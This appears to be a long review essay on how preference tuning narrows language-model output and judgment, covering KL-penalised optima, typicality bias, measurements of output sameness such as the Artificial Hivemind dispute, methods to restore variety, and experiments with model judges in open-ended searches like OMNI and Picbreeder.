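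The result also depends on the base model's probabilities. Suppose the base model favours B by 99 to 1, while 60% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, the tuned model still gives B more than 98% of the time. With β = 0.05, it gives A about 97% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the β at which the tuned model switches from favouring one answer to favouring the other. It equals the reward gap divided by the difference in log probability under the base model, which in this example is 0.405/4.595, or about 0.088. The tuned model gives both answers often only when β is close to this value. Because the value varies between pairs of answers, no single β would preserve variety for all of them.

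When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the base probabilities usually favoured one answer almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Differences in length may be the reason, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), which usually makes a longer answer far less probable. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences virtually disappear.

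Amplifying a majority can be useful when a question has a correct answer. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives it 98% of the time is an improvement. But if 60% of raters find one of two stories more interesting, the other 40% have not made a mistake. The fitted reward gap is the same in both cases, because the reward model learns only how often raters chose each option.

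The comparisons also leave out how strongly raters feel. If 30% of raters find an odd research idea fascinating and the other 70% slightly prefer a conventional one, then with β = 0.1 and equal base probabilities, the tuned model offers the odd idea about once in 4,800 attempts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a related result that pooling raters who use different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Under this rule, a candidate that most people find acceptable can defeat one that a minority would eagerly pursue.

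Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, the average of −log π(y). The optimum is then proportional to e^r, so a 60–40 preference produces a 60–40 split in answers. Their first version made OPT-1.3B write gibberish, because the reward model scores meaningless text unreliably and the new objective no longer kept the model near normal language. They then applied the bonus only to answers that the base model considers reasonably likely. Compared with standard tuning, this reduced the mismatch between the models' choices and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But a cut-off based on base probability may also exclude the unusual answers that are most useful in a search.

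### Raters' preference for typical text

Majority amplification can favour an unusual answer if most raters like it. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025, not the OMNI group) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to like familiar text. They call this typicality bias and base the claim on psychology findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

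They represent the bias by adding a term to the reward. If u(y) is the true usefulness of an answer, the raters' reward is

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y),

where α is the strength of the bias and the base probability stands in for familiarity. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The bias thus raises each base probability to a power greater than one. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, for example, the power is 3. Three equally useful answers with base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% then end up at about 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The rarest answer has almost disappeared, although no rater thought it any less useful.

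When answers differ greatly in usefulness, typicality has little influence on which one is preferred. The bias toward typical answers has the most effect where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories. It can also affect open-ended search, where nobody yet knows which new candidates will prove useful, so the choice between them can depend on familiarity.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and tested whether the more typical answer, meaning the one with the higher average log probability per token, tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard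 error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, so if the two were otherwise evenly matched, it would be preferred about 59% of the time.

The result is statistically clear, but typical text may also be better. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign it a higher probability for that reason. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect quality that the correctness score didn't measure.

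Zhang and colleagues also used five base models to check 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness scores, so differences in quality could explain even more of this result than of the earlier one.

The measured values of α cannot be used directly in the exponent 1 + α/β, because they apply to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of equal length n, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, it is 1.57 for ten-token answers, which would change answer probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to about 72%, 24% and 4%. For 200-token answers it is only 1.03, but it rises to 3.85 if β is 0.001. The evidence for typicality bias is therefore much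 stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of narrowing.

### Equally good answers and expected return

Even when raters have no bias, training can also make a model concentrate on one of several equally good outcomes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces this to the usual goal of maximising expected return, the average reward over the outcomes a model produces. A model learns from the outcomes it samples, so a common outcome contributes more to its training than a rare one with the same reward.

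Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and let aᵢ be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. For a simple model that chooses directly among outcomes and learns in very small steps, Sinha and colleagues show that

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose A and B are both good, with rewards of 1, and C is bad, with a reward of 0. The model starts by choosing A 50% of the time and the other two 25% each. The average reward is 0.75, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.25. But A's term in the equation is 0.5 × 0.25 and B's is 0.25 × 0.25, so A's lead over B grows. Solving the equation shows that when C has fallen to about 1%, A has reached 85% and B has dropped to 14%. A began twice as likely as B and is now six times as likely, even though their rewards are equal.

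Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change, though random sampling may still make a real model favor some outcomes over others. A KL penalty also changes the result. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, two answers with equal rewards have the same probability ratio at the optimum as in the base model, whatever the value of β. In the example, A would remain twice as likely as B. The penalty therefore limits this kind of collapse if training reaches its optimum, but it doesn't help a good answer that the base model rarely gives.

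In one experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a program moved around a grid with 35 routes to one outcome and seven to another with the same reward. Under standard training, the program found both outcomes early on, then settled almost entirely on the one with more routes, even when training included a bonus for randomness.

The correction divides each outcome's reward by its probability, estimated from a group of samples. Suppose A and B both have a reward of 1, and A appears 12 times among 16 samples and B four times. Each A then gets 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4. B's larger reward makes up for its being sampled less often. In theory, training then settles on probabilities proportional to the original reward.

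They tested the correction by training Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles with several valid solutions. On puzzles about cause and effect, the model's samples covered 16% of the valid solutions after standard GRPO training and 44% with the correction. On puzzles about reconstructing three-dimensional structures, coverage rose from 32% to 90%. A program can check each solution to these puzzles and detect when two are the same. Stories and research ideas rarely repeat word for word, so someone would have to decide which ones count as the same outcome before applying the correction to them.

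GX-Chen and colleagues correct for base probability instead. They set a threshold for a good answer, then raise the rewards of good answers that the base model rarely gives, by just enough to offset their rarity. Good answers with base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would then be equally likely. The method also removes reward differences among answers above the threshold, so an answer that a bare majority of raters prefers no longer gets nearly all the probability. But it can't help an answer that falls below the threshold because of the raters' shared taste.

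Narrow output may have causes other than preference tuning. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. Another study they cite found that some families of models lost most variety during preference tuning, while others lost it earlier, when they learned from example answers.

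### From a narrow generator to a narrow judge

All three mechanisms concern the answers a model gives to a prompt. When a model judges a story instead of writing one, the story is part of the prompt and the answer is a verdict. So a model that tells the same joke almost every time could still give a high score to a joke it would never write.

There is some evidence that models have learned more variety than they produce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to make choices in which every option should be equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, although the models could describe the correct distribution. The film study found that a model ranked films differently when asked to recommend them to a general audience. A judge may therefore be able to recognise unusual work as interesting if the prompt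 draws on what the model has learned.

The reward model, however, already scores outputs. If a search used one to rate candidates, any typicality bias in the raters' choices would directly affect the ratings. This would not necessarily amplify the majority's preference, because the score gap of 0.405 still represents a 60–40 split. The minority's preference is lost only if the search always picks the higher-scoring candidate.

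A language model that gives verdicts in words is more prone to majority amplification, because tuning can change the probabilities of the verdicts themselves. If 60% of raters favour "interesting" for some kind of candidate, a tuned model may give that verdict 98% of the time. If only 40% favour it, the model may call almost every such candidate boring. This would produce the narrow spread that Mishra and colleagues found in ratings from GPT-5 and o3, but they did not compare tuned models with base models, so the cause remains uncertain.

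Tuned models' judgments may also favour typical text. UltraFeedback, one of the four additional datasets that Zhang and colleagues checked, contains preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. GPT-4 also tended to prefer the more probable answer. It could have acquired this tendency from its original training text, from tuning or from both. Song describes how developers increasingly use models instead of human raters. In some systems the same model writes the answers and scores them, so a bias in its scoring influences what it learns to write next.

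A model may also favour work that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged answers that eight generators gave to medical questions, and the judges varied substantially in how much they preferred their own answers. A judge with a strong preference for its own work could have narrow taste if its writing is narrow, because it would reward candidates close to the few things it tends to write.

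Written criteria may also narrow a model's taste. Developers often train models using *constitutions* and scoring guides, which can include only what someone has managed to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compared written criteria with models trained directly on people's choices. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in journalism and mathematics, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gaps tended to appear where work was novel, clearly written or surprising. Giving written criteria more weight also made the preference models lose more of what the criteria had left out. A judge trained mainly on such criteria may therefore be weakest on the qualities that make a new idea interesting.

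Even an unbiased judge can cause narrowing if the search keeps only the top-rated candidates. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studied this in simulations that repeatedly generated data, kept the items closest to a reference and fitted the next generator to them. When new data replaced the old and each round had 100 or 300 samples, the smallest group in the data disappeared. When the data accumulated instead, the group survived but became less common. An archive that keeps its earlier results should therefore narrow less, although the simulations used simple statistical distributions, not language models. A search can also avoid the problem by keeping every candidate above a threshold, or by choosing candidates with probabilities that match the judge's uncertainty.

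In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the five judges that best predicted human preferences agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Similar tuning could explain this, but so could overlapping training text. By contrast, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found clear differences between judges. Answer length biased three of its four models but not the fourth, Skywork, which the researchers suggest may reflect differences in training.

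The direct test would compare a base model with its tuned version as judges of the same candidates. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) evaluated some base models, but it did not make this comparison because all nine of its judges were instruction-tuned. A fairer comparison than asking both versions to apply a scoring guide would show them the same worked examples and measure the probabilities they give to "interesting" and "boring". Neither version would then have to follow an instruction, which the tuned model may be better at. If tuning narrows taste, the tuned model's probabilities should be more extreme than the base model's on candidates that divide people, and its probability of "interesting" should be lower on unusual candidates that people like.

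## Measurements of sameness in model output, and attempts to restore variety

The mathematics of preference tuning predicts that tuned models will repeat themselves, but it doesn't predict how much. Several teams have measured the amount of repetition by giving many models the same open-ended requests many times and comparing the answers. Their results describe what models write, so they apply more directly to the generator in an open-ended search than to the judge.

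### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0.

The study compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated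 requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some answers from different models even shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. All 50 would have come from a single model if every model had its own way of answering.

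The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot of the 1,250 answers, most cluster around "time is a river" and the rest around "time is a weaver".

### The dispute over clusters and baselines

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and collected new answers from 15 mostly newer models. They argue that the two clusters are a product of the plot. In their own data, a two-dimensional plot captures only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers, and clustering methods that use all the dimensions find many more than two groups.

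In their most direct test, which doesn't use embeddings, Claude Fable 5 read each answer and noted what it compared time to. Among the original models, 90.2% of answers mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief, and 3.3% weaving. The rest included dozens of rarer comparisons. A single idea therefore dominates, so the two-cluster description is wrong and the answers are in one way even more uniform than it suggests. In the new data, the river appeared in 80.5% of all answers and 85.1% of those that offered only one metaphor.

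Time is also an unusually favourable example for showing sameness. Of 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, it produced the least varied answers within each model.

Their other main objection is that unrelated requests are too easy a baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so their similarity will be far above 0.1 even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering method had separated the ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Even against the stricter baseline,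 then, a similarity above 0.8 is two to three times as common among ordinary same-request pairs as among pairs with different ideas.

The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If answers didn't differ by model, 50 chosen at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 writers with different ideas.

Part of the dispute concerns wording. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as stating that the answers "form just two primary clusters". Another version of the paper describes "two visually prominent regions" of the plot and says that the unrelated requests only give a sense of scale.

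### A comparison with people

Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests are. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also have favoured that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a human baseline in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote the assistant's replies. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. Both they and Schaeffer and colleagues used the same embedding model as the original study:

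| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas, both from models | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

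The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. Models were more alike than people in every one of the 13 languages except Basque. The gap between one model and a group of people is larger, at 0.200. That comparison is less fair because it sets one writer against several, but it matches a search that uses one model to generate every candidate.

Length may explain some of the gap, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and used another embedding model, the gap between one model and a group of people hardly changed. They did not run this check on the comparison between different models, so the figure of 0.093 is less certain.

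Only part of the Artificial Hivemind claim still holds. A single model repeats itself much more than a group of people does, and answers from different models resemble one another somewhat more than answers from different people do. On some prompts, one idea also dominates the pooled answers. The evidence does not show that models have fewer ideas than people, because Davey and colleagues compared embeddings and did not label the ideas in the answers. A shared writing style could account for part of the difference.

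Better models may not produce more varied output. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translated into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were compared with people's. This is only a correlation, and a few of the weakest models looked varied because they wrote gibberish.

### The variety a model knows and the variety it shows

A model that keeps giving the same answer may still have learned others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this by asking GPT-4o to choose among options with stated probabilities, repeating each request in 200 separate calls. When the numbers 1 to 5 were supposed to be equally likely, 94.3% of calls returned the same number. When option A was supposed to come up 70% of the time and option B 30%, the model always chose A. Reversing the percentages made it choose B instead,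 so the instruction affected its choice, but the model could not follow the stated probabilities.

Random number choices also lacked variety. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When the researchers ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

The error is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the correct one. A model that always chooses A when it should do so 70% of the time has an error of 0.3. Across five tasks, the average error was between 0.43 and 0.52 when the model chose one option per call, even with instructions to reason step by step. When it described the whole distribution in a single call, the error was 0.03. The prompt had already given the probabilities, so the model only had to repeat them, which weakens the comparison.

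A test on opinion surveys is more informative, because there the model had to supply the probabilities itself. The test used 100 questions from surveys of Americans. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, each described in the prompt by age, sex, race, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated the overall distribution of answers in one call. The error was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the direct estimate, which means the direct estimate still put 22% of the probability in the wrong place. On a sample of 20 questions, 57% of the person-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. The model's direct estimates evidently reflected how much people disagree better than its individual answers did.

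Further training of the base models widened this gap. In three families of small models, the average error in choosing among options was about 0.20 for the base version and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned one. In the OLMo 2 family, the error rose at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after further reinforcement learning. Preference tuning therefore contributes to the increase but does not explain all of it. Mistral, one of the three families, showed a large gap even though its developer describes no training on human preferences.

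These results suggest asking an interestingness judge to estimate what share of readers would find a story interesting. If asked only whether the story is interesting, the judge may give the majority's verdict every time. With an estimate of 40%, the search can keep such stories 40% of the time. The search program should make the random choice, since the model is bad at that. However, none of these experiments tested judgments of interest, so a model's estimates of them could be much worse than its estimates of survey answers.

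Models also differ in the preferences they attribute to people. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models estimate how likely a given traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices stayed stable over repeated calls, but the models differed greatly from one another. Even among Llama models, switching to a different size changed the estimates more than varying the traveller or the context within one model. At most one of several conflicting estimates can be right, so anyone using them in a search should first check them against real people's choices. The disagreement is also evidence against a single taste shared by all models, at least for choices like these.

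When a search needs individual verdicts, varying the question helps a little. The survey researchers reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36, at no extra cost, by randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and where the description of the person appeared. This also brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, so the added variety was not just noise.

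### Models that are too varied

More variety is not always closer to what people do. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If option i has probability pᵢ, the chance of a coincidence is

C = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ².

They divide the model's C by the C of the people it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied, which they call over-dispersion. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, two of them agree half the time, so their C is 0.5. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and the other 5%, two of its answers match 90.5% of the time, so its C is 0.905 and the ratio is 1.81.

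They tested four small models on three large opinion surveys. Three had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth began close to 1. Exact matches between computer programs are too rare to count, so they measured the structural similarity of pairs of programs instead. Those ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were too uniform, while both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did.

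Some of this extra variety may be worthless. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, but the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, so a model that failed in many different ways would look varied by this measure.

Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on only a small amount of data could move a ratio away from 1. On one survey, the ratio for the model that started closest to 1 rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered.

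Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's C and people's C can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances of coincidence differ by at most 0.1. A model that matches people's distribution of answers closely enough must therefore have about as much variety as people do.

A ratio of 1 does not mean that the model agrees with people. If 90% of people prefer A and the model chooses B 90% of the time, the ratio is 1, although the model has the majority backwards. The method also needs a target. A survey provides one, but the aim of an open-ended search is to find results that nobody has produced yet, so matching the variety of existing human work might not be enough.

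### Asking for variety in the prompt

*Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety without retraining, and much of the repetition remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about other methods, because a reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's developers collected also found no gain in variety.

They tried rewording the request instead. The strongest version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This greatly increased the spread of the embeddings but had less effect on the ideas. Among answers with a classifiable idea, the share expressing the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. The share of unclassifiable answers also roughly doubled,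 which makes the count unreliable. Much of the measured gain in variety may therefore be in style.

Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' typicality bias, propose a method called Verbalized Sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers, usually five, each with its probability. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers "tell me a joke about coffee" with one particular joke but answers a request for a distribution of jokes with a varied set. A user can also ask only for answers with a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds produce more variety.

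By an embedding measure, the method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

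Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where most of the gain came from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities sometimes does harm. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only for all the answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities helped a small Llama model slightly.

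Verbalized Sampling also recovered much of the variety that preference tuning had removed. On the poem task, a Llama base model with 70 billion parameters had a variety score of 45.4%. After tuning, it scored 10.8% when asked directly and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling. The method caused some loss of quality, mainly in smaller models, but more elaborate versions improved quality in larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only judge of quality, so the quality scores partly reflect its preferences.

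The added variety is in subject matter as well as wording. Asked to continue "Without a goodbye", one model repeatedly wrote about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing during a set. The method also produced mathematics questions that were more useful for training. Models trained on 1,000 of them averaged 36.1% on three tests, compared with 34.3% for models trained on questions requested as a list and 30.6% for models trained on questions requested directly.

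But Verbalized Sampling tends to restore the training text's imbalances along with its variety. When Claude Sonnet 4 estimated probabilities for naming each US state, its estimates closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. A musical tradition that the training text rarely mentions will probably remain rare in the model's output. The judge also still has to choose among the five answers.

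### Rewarding rare answers during training

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to give more varied answers. Standard preference tuning often contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The paper's method samples a pool of answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and selects a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. It then trains the model to prefer the rarest answer in the high-scoring group to the most common answer in the low-scoring group. An answer can count as rare because it has a low probability under the model, because it uses unusual words, or because another model rates it as distinctive.

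In the first test of the method, models invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. GPT-4o used only 38 different occupations in 10,000 attempts. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a distinct value in 24.1% of its valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. Standard preference tuning that kept sampling new answers during training lowered this to 8.5%, while the new method raised it to 54.1% with about the same quality score. All valid answers counted as equally good in this task, so training could favour the rare ones without lowering quality.

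In another task, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. The new method produced 74.6% more distinct words than standard tuning, and the reward model's score fell by 6.4%. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of the standard model's 16 lists included "witness", while the most common word from the model tuned with the new method, "omniscient", appeared five times.

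Much of this variety disappeared when the original Llama model turned each list into a one-paragraph story. Stories based on the method's lists had only 15% more distinct words than those based on the standard model's lists, and scored about 2% lower. Counting words can't distinguish a new plot from new vocabulary, so it is unclear how much the method widened the range of ideas.

The reward model's scores still determine which answers count as good, so this method, like the threshold that GX-Chen and colleagues use, can't help a promising story that scores too low. A different reward model could count different answers as good, but the choice of reward model would then determine which kinds of rare answer the training encourages.

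Newer methods are meant to let users control how varied a model's answers are. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special markers that each trigger a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026) also trains models to give varied answers on demand, and reports that this training kept them exploring during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. In those fields a program can often check whether an unusual answer is correct, so the training depends less on anyone's taste.

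### Preference data from more varied raters

Changing a model's taste requires training it on different preferences, and recruiting more varied raters is not enough on its own. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that human preferences vary much more than the answers of many leading models, and that standard methods of collecting preferences fail to capture this variation. For example, if every candidate answer to a question about family duty stresses personal independence, a rater who values obedience to parents can only choose among versions of a view they reject. Their choice then reveals little about what they value.

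The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes the candidates in a set differ more than independent samples would. With these candidates, standard tuning methods learned diverse preferences better. Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset in which several people judge the same prompts and explain their choices, was built using this approach. Of the remedies here, this one addresses taste most directly, but as with ARABPREF, the reported differences concern values, not interests.

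Training can still remove the variety in better data. If developers pool everyone's choices into one reward and people split 60–40 between two options, the model can again pick the more popular one almost every time. To preserve the minority's taste, developers would have to train separate reward models for different groups or tell the model whose preferences to apply.

*Artificial Hivemind* includes data that could help test such judges. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models prompted as judges. The model scores matched the human ratings less closely for answers of similar average quality and for answers on which the raters disagreed.

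Part of this drop is a statistical effect, because a set of answers with nearly the same average rating has a lower noise ceiling. The comparison also tested judges only against the average rating. With 25 ratings for each answer, researchers could instead test whether a judge predicts the whole spread of ratings, as Mishra and colleagues did for mathematics problems.

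## Experiments that put a model's judgment inside a search

When a model's judgment guides a search, each choice shapes the next. A slight preference can build up over thousands of steps until items that match it fill the archive, or random variation may keep disrupting it. Researchers can't tell which will happen from the model's ratings of a fixed list or its answers to single requests. They have to run the search, then run it again with a different judge or with none.

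### OMNI's results on hand-picked tasks

Zhang and colleagues, who developed OMNI, made such a comparison in 2023. Some of their agents practised tasks drawn uniformly at random, some followed learning progress alone, and some used OMNI, which adds a language model's verdicts to learning progress. Each method had ten runs in each environment. An agent had learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the simulated kitchen. The median numbers of tasks learned were:

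| Environment | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, agents trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring, repeated tasks than agents trained with learning progress alone, even though OMNI gave them little practice at these tasks. Subtracting the interesting tasks from the totals leaves about 68 of the 90 repeated tasks for OMNI and 46 for learning progress alone. An agent that can find and chop wood evidently needs little extra training to collect seven pieces.

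Zhang and colleagues also built an oracle, a stand-in for a perfect judge. Agents trained with it did hardly any better than agents trained with the language model. But the researchers themselves had decided what counted as interesting. The 15 interesting tasks were Crafter's original 22 without the seven tied to survival. OMNI beat learning progress alone in two further versions of the experiment, where the boring tasks were compounds ("collect wood and make stone pickaxe") or synonyms instead of repeats.

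Repeats, compounds and synonyms all duplicate something already on the list of interesting tasks, so the judge showed that it can spot redundancy. That is useful, but a judge with very narrow taste could have passed the same test. Testing the breadth of a judge's taste would require distinct tasks that some people find worthwhile and others do not.

In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 invented the tasks instead of choosing them from a fixed list. The other two methods drew theirs from random sequences of up to ten kitchen states, such as a broken egg, then a potato in the sink and sliced bread. Most of these sequences were too hard to learn, so the gap between 13 tasks and two mainly reflects the difference between sensible tasks and random ones. A fairer control would have asked GPT-4 for learnable kitchen tasks without mentioning interest.

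### What OMNI-EPIC added

Faldor and colleagues ran a control of this kind for OMNI-EPIC, their system that writes each task as code and has a second judge check it. They removed the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and switched off the second judge. In another control, they removed the archive. To get long runs with less computation, they skipped training and assumed the agent solved every task. They then represented each task's text and code as a point on a plane, laid a grid over the plane, and counted the squares that contained at least one task.

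The full system filled significantly more squares than either control. Asking a model for interesting tasks therefore widened this search, which is evidence that a model's taste doesn't always narrow one. The evidence is weak because each version had only three runs. Even if two versions were equivalent, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other a tenth of the time by chance.

The comparison also can't separate the judge's effect from the generator's, because Faldor and colleagues removed the judge and the request for interesting tasks together. In one shorter run with real training, the agent learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the second judge rejected only one. If that is typical, most of the gain came from the generator's prompt.

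Faldor and colleagues' other measure counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the agent eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting given the archive. The full system also scored higher on this measure, over five runs with training. But it had an obvious advantage, because it uses a model's ratings of interest to filter its tasks, and another model's ratings of interest help determine the score. The fifty people in a user study judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may resemble environments in the model's training data, although they could not find the same ones online.

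### Picbreeder with models in place of people

Picbreeder provides a human search for comparison, which OMNI and OMNI-EPIC lack. The website was open from 2008 to about 2016 and let visitors breed images without any set goal. A small neural network drew each image by turning the position of every pixel into a colour and a brightness. Visitors picked the images they liked from a grid as parents, and the site produced a new generation through random mutation. They could publish a result to a shared archive at any time, and anyone else could continue breeding from it.

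Picbreeder is a well-known source of stepping stones. One line of published images runs from a face to an eye, then to a frog, then to a car. A visitor who wanted a car would have had little reason to keep the frog. Earlier researchers tried and failed to evolve some of the site's images by aiming directly at them.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. At the start of a session, the model sees 100 images from the archive, including the top-rated, the newest and some random ones, and either continues from one of them or starts from scratch. For 20 generations, it looks at 15 images at a time, picks one or more as parents, and may adjust the mutation strength. It then publishes one image with a title. Separate calls to the model rate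 published images from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main model, and each setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions.

This design separates the judge from the generator much better than OMNI-EPIC does. Random mutation produces the images and the model mostly chooses among them, so if the archive is narrow, the model's choices are the likely cause.

Earle and colleagues compared the archives on four measures:

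- Semantic recall is how closely the archive's best match for each of 1,824 common objects resembles that object, according to a model that compares images with words.
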